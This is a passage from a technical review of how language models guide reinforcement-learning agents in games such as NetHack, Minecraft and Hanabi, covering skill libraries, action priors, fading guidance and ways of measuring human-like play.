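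- Alternate between the first three levels until the agent has at least 20 gold pieces and has defeated 25 monsters, then try to quit the game. MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8% of games.
- Stay on the first level until reaching experience level 4, then sell a collected item to a shopkeeper and survive for another 300 steps. It succeeded in 7.1%.
- Reach the Delphi, but only after finding the Gnomish Mines and eating there when hungry. It succeeded in 7.9%.

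Neither the language model choosing keystrokes nor agents trained on a single reward ever completed any of these tasks. A program can easily keep track of what the agent has already done by storing it in a variable. An agent trained on a single reward has to learn both the order of the steps and how to carry them out.

The selecting programs still made mistakes. One program for the third task runs the Discoverer twice in the Mines and then leaves for the Delphi. It records the meal as eaten when it starts the second run, without checking whether the agent has eaten. The model's own test uses a simplified imitation of the game, so it is unlikely to catch this. The user's prompt included an explanation of how the Mines connect to the main dungeon and an instruction to use the Discoverer there to find food, which is more help than the task description suggests.

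#### Learning easy and hard skills together

Training the skills in the same games was essential. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate games, most of them never learned to earn their own reward. An untrained Merchant, for example, is unlikely to find a shopkeeper, because it first has to survive and explore several levels. It would have to learn to do everything the Discoverer and Descender do before it could start learning to trade.

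When the skills were trained in the same games, the easier ones improved first and brought the agent to shops and altars, where it could practise the harder ones. This order was unplanned and arose because the Merchant and Worshipper skills start only in suitable places, which the agent rarely reached at first.

The five skills shared a single network, with an extra input indicating the active skill. Giving each skill its own output layer made performance collapse. The researchers suspect that frequently used skills disrupted the learning of rare ones, since the Discoverer ran almost 50 times as often as the Worshipper.

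### How much ready-made skills help

MaestroMotif differs from its competitors in too many ways to show what skills contribute by themselves. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) isolates that contribution with CodeHack, a fixed library of 78 NetHack skills written by hand in Python. The experiment therefore tests how useful good skills are, not how an agent could learn them.

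The skills include exploring, fighting nearby monsters, putting on a helmet and escaping from an emergency. A skill returns control when it finishes, when the agent loses health or when a new enemy comes within reach. Cupiał and colleagues gave 14 language models the same kind of text description of the game and the same map memory. The models could choose keystrokes, skills or both.

| Average over 14 models | Keystrokes | Both | Skills |
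|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Progression is an estimate of how often human players who reach the same dungeon or experience level go on to win. A value of 1.98% is nearly three times 0.69%, but it still means most games ended on the first few levels. Each game had a limit of 5,000 steps.

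The cost averages depend heavily on GPT-5, which cost $50.41 per game with keystrokes and $6.44 with skills. Without it, the averages would be about $0.81 and $0.14, still a saving of more than 80%. Skills are cheaper because a program carries out many steps between queries, so they required only about a fifth as many queries.

GPT-5 was also the strongest player in the comparison. With skills, it reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games and the Gnomish Mines in 47%, compared with only 3% for each when it used keystrokes. On seven smaller tasks from MiniHack, skills raised its success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. On one task, which required finding a wand of death and using it on a dangerous monster, its success rate rose from 28% to 97%.

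Skills contribute to these gains in two ways. They save the model from typing sequences such as the throw command, the letter of an item and a direction, and they contain their programmers' knowledge of how to fight or where to search for hidden doors. The experiment doesn't measure these advantages separately, so a library written by less experienced players might help much less.

#### When no skill fits

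No fixed skill library covers everything that can happen in NetHack. In one game, GPT-5 entered a vault, where a guard demanded that it drop its gold. CodeHack has no skill for that, but the model could also use keystrokes in this game. It opened unrelated menus and walked back and forth before it dropped all 650 gold pieces, followed the guard's corridor out and went back to using skills. Cupiał and colleagues note that GPT-5 sometimes switches to keystrokes too late or uses them aimlessly.

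A more systematic test removed one family of skills at a time. Removing the skills for exploring and using stairs reduced performance the most. Agents that could also use keystrokes generally lost less than agents with skills alone. Agents with both kinds of action achieved 95% of the progression of agents with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost.

#### Learning to choose skills

Cupiał and colleagues also used RL to train two small language models to choose actions, with the change in game score as the reward. After the same number of updates, the models that chose keystrokes reached an average dungeon level of 1.5, and those that chose skills reached 5.2. The models with skills had started deeper, but they still improved 7.2 times as much.

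Each update contained the same number of decisions. Because one decision to use a skill can cover many keystrokes, each update included more gameplay for the models with skills. These models also learned faster per hour of training, so this difference alone doesn't explain the result.

The advantage didn't carry over completely to other tasks. After training in NetHack, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, doubled its average success rate in MiniHack when it used keystrokes, from 12.2% to 24.8%. When it used skills, its success rate rose only from 56.5% to 61.8%, and it got worse at the wand of death task.

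### Language models that build their own tools

Newer models can do much of this without a human-made skill library. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes what appears to be the first recorded NetHack win by a language-model agent, on 21 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie through a text terminal and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns.

GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software for interacting with the game. In January, Kenny had believed that a win would require carefully hand-built software for this. The model could send several actions at once, let helper programs do tedious work and keep its notes in files. It also had access to the game's source code.

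The same model did much worse without such tools on a standard NetHack test, where it saw only the last 16 observations and couldn't write programs. Its best of five games reached a progression of 20.61%, according to published results cited in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The two results aren't a controlled comparison, because the winning agent also had the source code and played under different conditions.

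Fox and colleagues' own experiment gives cleaner evidence about one kind of tool, a searchable log of everything that has happened. They had a GPT-5.6 coding agent play five games in a row in the same dungeon, either with the log or with only the notes it chose to keep. The best of the five games averaged 24.5% progression with the log and 13.5% without it. The highest result with the log was 40.8%, although by then the agent could have learned the dungeon's layout from earlier games.

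In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the ability to write programs mattered as much as the log. An agent using GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them and 38.3% when it could also run Python. In one maze game, the agent wrote a simulation of the rules and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves, step-by-step work that a skill would otherwise do.

One win does not show that language models play NetHack reliably. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the wins so far, by both AI models and hand-written bots, as narrow, with lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their software-testing company, Antithesis, reports that its system finds a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. The system searches through possible continuations of the game, whereas an ordinary player gets only one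 life.

Agents have also finished Minecraft by writing programs. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, an open-source library for writing Minecraft bots. They wrote 2,783 programs and defeated the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

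The agents had stone tools after six minutes and iron tools after 14. They reached the dragon's world after 13.5 hours. The final battle was much harder, and they spent another 13 hours destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon. Minecraft players come back to life after dying, and the agents died 605 times in total. This was a single run on the Easy setting, so it doesn't show how often such a team would succeed.

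An agent can control its character well and still make bad decisions about what to do. In a separate 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system but spent several hours growing potatoes after a monster blew up its character, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

### Where fast controllers still matter

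NetHack waits for the player's next move, so a slow model is at no disadvantage, but many other games run in real time. GPT-6 Astra recently completed Portal, a puzzle game in which the player moves and aims in three dimensions. Notebookcheck reports that the game paused whenever the model needed to think, then ran in real time while the model carried out its planned moves. The run took 24 hours and cost $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

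A robot can't pause a falling cup while a language model works out a response, so the model has to prepare one in advance or a faster controller has to react without it. For many jobs, that controller can be ordinary code, like the robot-arm programs that Claude Opus 5.5 developed. For movements that are hard to code, it can be a skill learned through RL. A language model could still decide when to start that skill, as the one in SayCan did in 2022.

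Fast controllers also save money when an agent repeats the same job many times. GPT-5's keystroke games cost about $50 each and lasted at most 5,000 steps, so each step cost at least a cent. Motif's agents avoid this cost because they don't consult a language model while they play. A cent per step may be acceptable for a single attempt to win NetHack, but it would be expensive for a robot that tidies a house every day.

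## Action preferences taken from a language model

SayCan used a language model's probabilities to choose among skills. Similar probabilities can guide an agent's individual low-level actions if they are used in its training. The agent still learns from the task reward, but it favours actions to which the model gives a high probability, and it can act without the model once training ends. Hu and Sadigh (2023) call their version instructRL in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*. They wanted agents that people can cooperate with, which requires behaviour that a human partner can anticipate.

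### How the pull works

For each possible action, a program gives the language model a person's instruction, a description of what the agent has observed and a description of the action. The program then turns the model's outputs into a probability p(a) for every action a, and these probabilities together are the prior.

In Q-learning, the agent estimates Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards it can expect after taking action a in state s. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration. An instructRL agent takes the action with the highest value of

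Q(s, a) + λ log p(a)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′) + λ log p(a′)

The added term affects which action the agent chooses, but it never counts as reward. Q therefore remains an estimate of the task reward.

The version for PPO penalises distance from the prior. The agent maximises

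expected discounted reward − λ KL(π ‖ p), where KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

The KL divergence is 0 when the policy π matches the prior, and it grows as the policy favours actions that are unlikely under the prior. Hu and Sadigh write this objective with a plus sign, but they add the divergence to the loss that training minimises, so it works as a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form for tuning language models, which subtracts the divergence.

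### Choosing a convention in Say-Select

Hu and Sadigh invented a small game, Say-Select, to show the purpose of the prior. Five numbered balls lie in front of two players, Alice and Bob. Some are worth 1 point and the others −1. Alice can see the values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see the values, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. Each ball Bob picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1.

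People would expect Bob to pick up the ball that Alice names, but two learning programs can play perfectly with any of the 120 ways to pair five numbers with five balls. Bob could take ball 4 whenever Alice says 1, for example, provided that Alice has learned the same code. Ordinary Q-learning arrived at different codes in different runs. Each code worked perfectly for the two programs that had learned it together, but a person would have had to work it out.

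The researchers then gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, rated Bob's actions, while Alice used ordinary Q-learning. With λ at 0.25, the pair settled on the natural convention in all ten runs.

In a hypothetical example, Alice says 3, and the prior gives ball 3 a probability of 0.6 and each of Bob's five other actions 0.08. The added terms are 0.25 × log 0.6 = −0.13 for ball 3 and 0.25 × log 0.08 = −0.63 for each of the others, so ball 3 leads by 0.5. Early in training the Q-values are about equal, so this lead makes Bob pick up ball 3. Alice then learns that naming a good ball earns a point, and after that the rewards themselves support the convention.

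The instruction doesn't cover when to stop, and GPT-J couldn't infer it, so Alice and Bob learned it from the rewards. When no good balls are left, Alice repeats the last number and Bob quits. Picking up ball 3 again would lose a point, for a total of about −1.13, while quitting earns 0, for a total of −0.63. At this strength, the prior is too weak to override a clear difference in reward, though it can break a tie.

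### Two conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Three wrong plays end the game, and under Hu and Sadigh's rules the score is then 0.

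A hint may mean that the partner should play a card or save it. Experienced players often use colour hints for cards to play and rank hints for cards to save, although the reverse would work equally well. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much people read into hints beyond their literal content. In recorded human games, the cards people played failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal hints and visible cards predicted. In simulated games between rule-based programs, the difference was close to zero. The human games came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely less on conventions.

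Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. Given an instruction and the partner's last action, GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to questions such as whether to play the card in a certain position. In the Q-learning version, an action with a yes had a lead of λ points over an action with a no, and λ started at 0.15. Hu and Sadigh discarded the exact probabilities because these also reflected irrelevant preferences, such as for one card position over another. They collected all the answers before training, and the language model cost about $200 for the whole project.

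Training started from an agent that already played Hanabi well. The agent gave both kinds of hint and played only cards that it knew to be safe, without relying on conventions. The language model therefore only had to show it which convention to adopt.

Both instructions produced the intended style with little loss of skill. Paired with copies of themselves, the Q-learning agents averaged 23.8 points with the colour instruction and 23.9 with the rank instruction, compared with 24.0 without a prior. A simpler instruction made GPT-3.5 answer about 3% of the questions wrongly, but the resulting agents were almost identical. When the researchers flipped answers at random, cooperation with the original agents became noticeably worse only once more than 10% to 15% of the answers were flipped.

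However, the prior had to be applied during training to be effective. Adding it to an already trained Q-learning agent hardly improved the agent's play with instructed partners and worsened its self-play.

### What helped human partners

Ten people each played three games in random order: one with the ordinary Q-learning agent, one with an instructRL agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and one with the other instructRL agent after reading its instruction. The last column of the table can be calculated from the first two, since lost games score 0.

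| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average in games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| instructRL, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| instructRL, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Training with the prior helped people only when they knew the instruction, and almost all of the gain came from losing fewer games. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points, so the first two averages are too close to tell apart, but the third is clearly higher.

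Knowing the instruction helped because the agent followed it. On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average of 6.0 to the statement that the agent's strategy matched its instruction. The prior thus produced an agent whose strategy could be described briefly. The ordinary agent mixed colour and rank hints, which would be harder to summarise. No participants read a description of the ordinary agent, so the study doesn't show how much a description alone would have helped.

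Hu and Sadigh wrote in 2023 that even the largest language model did not play Hanabi at a human level. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 later models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players and more than 23 for specialised agents. The scoring was more generous than Hu and Sadigh's, because teams kept their points after losing.

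Newer models can still follow conflicting conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* describes a small game in which Gemini 3 Pro used the hint "1" to point out a playable red card.

The hint also covered an older card that was no longer playable. GPT-5.2 took the hint to mean that both cards were safe, played the older one and lost the pair's only life. According to the 2026 paper, this happened because only one of the two models was following a convention among human players that every card a hint points out will eventually be playable.

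### Actions without good descriptions

InstructRL needs a description of every action. Even in Hanabi, the descriptions were coarse. All five rank hints shared the phrase "hint rank to my partner", so the prior could not favour one rank over another. A robot's action may be a list of joint angles, which no phrase usefully describes. Hu and Sadigh name this as a limitation of their method.

*LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) takes guidance from the language model's internal representations. Small networks convert each state and action in recordings of expert behaviour into vectors that Llama 2 7B can process alongside the written task. A new output layer learns to predict the expert's next action from the model's internal representations. This predictor then stays fixed while a much smaller policy learns through PPO, with a penalty for giving low probability to the actions the predictor favours.

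LaGO raised the average success rate from PPO's 15.1% to 27.2% in CLEVR-Robot, where the agent rearranges balls by choosing from 40 predefined movements. In Meta-World, where four continuous numbers control a robot arm, the rate rose from 2.7% to 15.2%. The Meta-World gain was largest on tasks that the recordings covered, where success rose from 2.3% to 23.3%. On the hardest new tasks, it rose only from 0.5% to 5.8%.

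The PPO agent had no expert recordings, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the language model's knowledge from that of the experts' knowledge. Replacing Llama 2 with the smaller TinyLlama 1.1B made the results clearly worse, and sometimes worse than PPO's, which suggests the choice of language model matters. When the predictor controlled the robot directly, it did better than the agent it had guided. LaGO's practical advantage is that the final policy has about 57,000 parameters instead of 7 billion.

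### Guiding only the start of a search

An agent that plans ahead has a related problem, because the future states it predicts have no descriptions. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, train a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and search through possible continuations before each move. The root of the search is the current state, which the game describes in text. Later states exist only as vectors inside the network. The language model therefore influences only the root, where the search starts from the probabilities

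P(a) = (1 − α) × world model's probability + α × language model's probability

with α at 0.5. In one text adventure, the agent kept walking north into a closet and back out. The world model still favoured north, while the language model favoured west, towards a hallway. Suppose the world model gives north 0.7 and west 0.1, and the language model gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The mixture is then 0.40 for north and 0.45 for west. The search examines west more closely than it otherwise would, and the predicted rewards help determine the move.

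In four text adventures, PriorZero reached high scores sooner or ended with higher scores than UniZero, a similar planner without a language model. Over 18 levels of the grid world BabyAI, its average return was only slightly higher (0.82 versus 0.79). The actions in these games already have names, such as "go to red ball 1". Guiding only the root of the search therefore removes the need to describe every state, but the actions still need descriptions.

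### The cost of a permanent pull

In Say-Select the pull cost nothing, because it chose between equally good conventions. If the model favours a worse action, a permanent pull does harm even after the agent has learned the true rewards. For a single decision with a KL penalty, the best policy is

π(a) proportional to p(a) × exp(r(a)/λ)

where r(a) is the reward for action a. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) discusses this result for language models. However much the agent learns, the prior remains part of the formula.

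Suppose the right action earns 1, the wrong one earns 0, and the prior gives the right action a probability of only 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses correctly 99.6% of the time. This falls to 36% with λ at 0.25 and 3% with λ at 1. The Q-learning version switches more abruptly. With λ at 0.25, the prior favors the wrong action by 0.25 × log 99 = 1.15, which exceeds the reward difference of 1, so the agent takes the wrong action every time except when exploring. If the prior for an action is exactly 0, the KL penalty rules that action out completely, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

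PriorZero's experiments show a similar drawback. When Xiong and colleagues kept the language model fixed, it helped early in training but later limited the agent's performance, even in one of the simpler games. They therefore retrain it on the world model's estimates of which actions work best, alternating 2,000 updates of the world model with 200 of the language model. Training both from the start failed badly in the harder game, because the untrained world model gave the language model misleading feedback.

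### Guidance that fades

Another solution is to weaken the pull during training. Hu and Sadigh halved λ at regular intervals in the Q-learning version, from 0.15 to just under 0.01. The agents kept their conventions, as one would expect, because a player who is alone in abandoning a shared convention loses points. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), on defending computer networks, describes giving agents a bonus for following a teacher's advice and shrinking that bonus by 10% at each training interval.

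*MIRA* applies fading to the advantage, A = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the state under the current policy. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely. When rewards are rare, the estimated advantages are close to 0 at first, so MIRA adds a second signal, the utility U, based on a memory of promising action sequences. A language model supplies the first sequences, and the agent adds better ones as it finds them. For each step,

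U = confidence × estimated reward × goal match × similarity

Similarity is 1 if the agent takes the same action as a stored sequence in the same place and facing the same way, and 0.7 if only the direction differs. With a confidence of 0.8, an estimated reward of 0.9 and a perfect goal match, an identical step has a utility of 0.72. The agent then learns from the shaped advantage

ηA + ξU

With η at 1 and ξ at 0.25, an advantage of 0.01 becomes 0.19. As training continues, ξ falls towards 0 and η rises towards 1, until only the ordinary advantage matters.

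#### What the convergence argument assumes

The argument requires that A and U stay within fixed limits, that ξ is always smaller than η, and that the two weights eventually reach 0 and 1. It also requires each update to change the policy only slightly. PPO removes the incentive for large changes but doesn't strictly prevent them. Under these assumptions, the shaped updates approach ordinary PPO updates, so in the long run any policy at which PPO would stop changing is also a stopping point for MIRA.

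This does not guarantee the best policy, because PPO can converge to a poor one, and early guidance may affect which policy it reaches. The argument also leaves open how much bad guidance reduces performance in a training run of limited length.

The requirement that ξ reaches 0 is essential, because a utility with a fixed weight could go on influencing the policy. *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026), a shorter paper on the same approach, uses A + ξU and suggests that the utility's contribution naturally becomes negligible as the advantages become more reliable. But reliable advantages are not necessarily large, and true advantages always average 0 over the agent's own choices in a state.

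#### Fading in practice

On FrozenLake, a simple grid with holes to avoid, PPO eventually caught up with MIRA, so the guidance saved time without changing the final result. In DoorKey, MIRA succeeded in 95.3% of tests on new layouts and PPO in 2.3%. LLM4Teach, which trains an agent to follow a language model's advice, reached 97.0%, but its difference from MIRA was not statistically significant. In a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, LLM4Teach needed more than 500 queries to the language model, while MIRA used about 30.

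MIRA needed to make some of its queries during training. In DoorKey, the final return was 0.30 with only the memory prepared beforehand and 0.90 when the agent could make ten more queries during training. These queries can add sequences to the memory or directly lower the probability of actions that the language model advises against.

MIRA also performed fairly well when given bad advice late in training. When the researchers switched to another language model and turned off the filter for unreliable suggestions, learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly. This was an easy test because the agent already had a good policy and memory by then. Using a different model from the start made a larger difference. Gemma 3 recommended checking the door after picking up any object, and the agent wasted steps and performed poorly. Fading out the advice limits how long it influences the agent,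 but the agent has already followed it for part of training.

Guidance can also fade too early. The strength of LaGO's guidance stays constant, and Liu, Huang and Wu suggest reducing it as the agent improves. In Meta-World, though, the predictor still outperformed the agent after 20 million training steps. A schedule based only on the number of steps could have removed the guidance while the agent still had much to learn from it. Comparing the agent's success rate with the predictor's would be a better way to decide when to remove the guidance.

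## Human-likeness of agents guided by language models

An agent that follows a convention people know is easier to cooperate with, as Hu and Sadigh found in Hanabi, but it may still play unlike any person. Klissarov and colleagues make the stronger claim that agents trained with Motif, which turns a language model's judgements of NetHack messages into a reward, behave more like human players. This is plausible because language models learn from what people write, although text about a game is not a record of how people play it. "Human-like" can also mean at least four things.

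### Four meanings of "human-like"

The easiest claim to test is that an agent gets similar results to people, which requires only human results on the same task. For Atari games, researchers often use the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − score of random play) / (average human score − score of random play)

*LLM-Explorer* (2025) uses a language model to adjust how an RL agent explores. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the average person scores 100%, it raised the agent's score from 17.75% to 69.71% in the game Freeway, but only from 0.26% to 0.59% in Alien. Even a score of 100% would not show that an agent plays like a person, because very different ways of playing can earn the same number of points.

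Researchers need recordings of human games to claim that an agent's paths or choices are similar to people's. The most direct test compares what people and the agent do in identical situations. *Human-like AI in Strategy Games* (van Ham, 2025) reviews such tests and explains that this works in chess and Go, where thousands of people may have reached the same position. In most complex games, though, people and agents rarely face the same situation. Comparing single moves can also mislead, because two players may make different moves as part of the same strategy, or the same move for different reasons. Many researchers therefore compare summaries of whole games, such as how often a player attacks.

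Whether an agent learns a game over time as people do is a separate question, and answering it requires records that begin with each player's first attempt. People and the curious agent both finished Dubey and colleagues' simple game, but the agent needed over a thousand times as many actions, so they didn't learn it in the same way. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) recorded 21 to 30 students per game over repeated attempts.

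Finally, observers may mistake an agent for a human. Testing this requires judges, who should also watch real people play so that researchers know how often the judges recognise a person as human. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) tested which behaviour judges prefer. It used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated driving, and people chose the better of two videos of the resulting drivers. These choices determined each driver's Elo rating, a measure also used to rank chess players, and the search for reward functions could stop when a driver's rating reached human level. Because the ratings measure preference, a driver could reach that level without anyone mistaking it for a person.

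### Motif's style of play

Klissarov and colleagues compared three NetHack agents. One learned from the game score, one from the language model's judgements and one from both.

The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon because reaching new levels and collecting the gold there raise the score. This is risky, since deeper levels have stronger monsters and the agent had gained little experience. The agent trained only on judgements killed more monsters, reached higher experience levels and survived longer. The agent trained on both rewards died sooner than that agent, but it descended with better combat skills and collected more gold and points.

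Klissarov and colleagues describe the survival-centred style as closer to a human player's, but they compare only agents and include no recorded human games to show how long people survive, how many monsters they kill or how deep they go. The result therefore shows only that the agent's style agrees with the researchers' intuition about how people play.

For their later system, MaestroMotif, Klissarov and colleagues had the language model judge recordings of human NetHack games, but they did not use these recordings as a standard for the agents' behaviour.

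Surviving for a long time near the top of the dungeon isn't distinctively human either. *NetHack Is Hard to Hack* (2023) examined thousands of games by AutoAscend, the hand-written program that won a 2021 NetHack competition. In many games, the program spent a very large number of turns on the first level and never went far beyond it. In others it descended quickly, sometimes as far as level 11. An average over all its games would describe neither pattern, so a comparison with people should use the full distribution of games.

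#### Sparing the pet

The most striking difference Klissarov and colleagues report is in how often agents killed the pet that accompanies each player from the start of the game. The pet can fight monsters and pick up objects, but killing it earns points, and a living pet deprives the agent of points whenever it kills a monster the agent could have killed. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of cases. The agent trained on judgements did so in 33.4%, plus or minus 25.14 percentage points, even though it achieved a higher score. The wide margin leaves the size of the difference uncertain, but not its direction.

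Klissarov and colleagues argue that most people would not kill the pet unless the game forced them to. They give no figure for human players, so 33.4% could still be far above the human rate.

The comparison also does not show why the rate fell. Messages about kicking the kitten were among those the reward model rated lowest, which suggests that the language model's preferences were against hurting pets. But Motif sets the lower half of its rewards to zero, so these messages carried no penalty. Much of the fall may come from removing the points for killing the pet. An agent trained only on a novelty bonus would have helped to separate these explanations, because it would have received neither the points nor rewards based on the language model's preferences.

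The prompt also affects how the agent plays. When Klissarov and colleagues told the language model to prefer agents that engage in combat, the message "Really attack the little dog?" was among those that rose most in the ranking. The resulting agent killed 150% more monsters than an agent whose prompt contained no hint about how to play. A prompt about gold led to 106% more gold, and one about descending led to 17% more descents. Because the same language model can produce several styles of play, a claim that an agent is human-like needs to specify which human players it resembles.

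### Score and what players value

The game score is a poor measure of how well someone plays NetHack. *BALROG* notes that people can win with a few hundred thousand to several million points, and that experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Agents can also raise their score without getting closer to winning. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that many teams in the competition did this instead of going deeper into the dungeon.

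In the MaestroMotif study, Klissarov and colleagues tested whether high-scoring agents also do things that NetHack players value, such as finding the Gnomish Mines, trading with shopkeepers and checking items for curses. Neither these agents nor agents that had learned by imitating an expert did these things often.

Even adding a reward for the task barely helped. Agents that received both the task reward and the score completed an average of 0.01 transactions with shopkeepers, compared with 0.66 for MaestroMotif. They identified no items as cursed or blessed, while MaestroMotif identified an average of 1.6.

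The researchers drew these tasks from earlier NetHack research and a player's guide to the game. The tasks are reasonable examples of what players care about, but they don't measure how much players value each one. Because the tasks also suit MaestroMotif's skills, the result is stronger evidence that the score is a poor measure of good play than that MaestroMotif plays like a person.

#### Measuring progress from human games

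*BALROG* introduced the progression measure that Cupiał and colleagues used to compare keystrokes with skills. Its creators took a dataset of recorded games and noted the dungeon levels and experience levels that each player reached and whether the player won. From this they estimated a person's chance of winning after reaching each level. If d is the deepest dungeon level an agent reaches and x is its highest experience level, then

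progression = the larger of p(win | d) and p(win | x)

The starting levels count as 0%, and winning counts as 100%. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of people who reach dungeon level 6 go on to win, and 3% of people who reach experience level 8 do. An agent that reaches both has a progression of 3%.

Low progression values partly reflect how rarely people win, so a progression of 2% doesn't mean that an agent has completed a fiftieth of the game. On one public server, about 0.96% of games that ended in January 2024 were wins, according to an updated version of *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023).

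Cupiał and colleagues call progression their main measure of "human-like game progress". It shows better than the score whether an agent is getting closer to winning, but it doesn't measure whether the agent plays like a person. People who reach dungeon level 10 have usually gained experience and equipment on the way, and their chance of winning reflects this. An agent that runs straight down the stairs gets the same credit, even if it is about to die. Its low experience level doesn't reduce its progression, because the formula takes the larger of the values for dungeon level and experience level. Progression could therefore reward the hurried descent that Klissarov and colleagues consider less human.

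### Teaching an agent with human descriptions

A language model that knows what people know doesn't necessarily make human-like choices. *BALROG* reports that GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food while playing NetHack, even though it correctly answered, when asked, that doing so is dangerous.

In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) used human language to shape how an RL agent represents its task. They measured whether the agent's inductive bias, its tendency to expect some patterns rather than others before seeing much evidence, became more like people's.

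Their task uses a 4 × 4 board of red and white tiles, all but one of which start covered. The player has to uncover every red tile and as few white ones as possible. A player who expects the right kind of pattern needs fewer guesses.

#### Boards that people expect

Kumar and colleagues obtained patterns that match human expectations by showing participants boards with one tile hidden. Each participant chose a colour for the hidden tile, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next participant saw the updated board with a different tile hidden. Repeating this many times produces boards that people find likely, and the researchers collected descriptions of the 500 most common.

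They also needed similar boards that did not come from human choices. They trained a neural network to predict hidden tiles on the human-made boards with more than 99% accuracy, then used it to generate boards by the same step-by-step process. The number of red tiles did not differ significantly between the two sets.

People did better on the human-made boards, while an ordinary RL agent did better on the machine-made ones, even though it had trained only on human-made boards. The agent had learned to perform the task, but with a different bias from people's.

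#### What changed the agent's bias

Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent a second job during training. As well as choosing tiles, it had to predict a vector that represented the whole board. The quantity that training minimises became

loss = PPO loss + c × prediction error

where c sets the importance of the second job and the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and correct vectors. In the main experiment, these vectors came from human descriptions. Between 9 and 12 people described each board, and a network similar to the one in ELLM turned their sentences into vectors. Other agents predicted different representations as controls.

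| What the agent learned to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Machine-made |
| Human descriptions | Human-made |
| Automatic text listing the row and column of every red tile | Machine-made |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Programs that draw the board, with reusable parts | Human-made |
| Programs that draw the board, without reusable parts | No significant difference |

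The agent that learned from human descriptions did better than the ordinary agent on human-made boards and worse on machine-made ones. Better general ability would have helped on both. Learning from English text or from the position of every red tile doesn't explain the pattern either, because the automatic descriptions used as a control provided both and did not produce it.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to abstraction. A person may describe several tiles as a "U shape", while the automatic text lists them one by one. The programs, which came from a system called DreamCoder, support this explanation. DreamCoder can save pieces of code it uses often and reuse them as new commands. When it was able to do this, its programs led to human-like results without any language. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs of this kind.

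This is a stricter test than matching an average human score, because the agent had to share people's weaknesses as well as their strengths. But it measures only how many white tiles a player uncovers, not whether agents and people choose tiles in the same order. The boards are also tiny, and the agent learned from descriptions of the same kind of board it had to solve. Motif's reward carries much less specific information about how people see a situation, so Kumar and colleagues' result makes Motif's claim more plausible but does not confirm it.

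### Human style and human appearance

Players might not recognise an agent as human even if it played in a measurably human style. Van Ham, at Delft University of Technology, tested this with opponents that used no language model, in a strategy game where two players recruit soldiers and try to destroy each other's tower.

One opponent followed fixed rules. The other two learned through RL, one with two layers of policies and the other with three. Both had separate policies for decisions such as which soldiers to recruit and which targets to attack. Neither learned from human games.

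For each game, a program calculated three numbers: aggressiveness, management (defence and looking after resources) and exploration. It scaled them to add up to 1, so that they described a player's style and not the amount of activity. To compare an opponent's style with people's, van Ham used the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the style being compared, μ is the average human style, and Σ describes how much the three numbers vary and how they vary together. If style were a single number, this would be the number of standard deviations between x and the human average. A gap therefore counts for more where people differ little.

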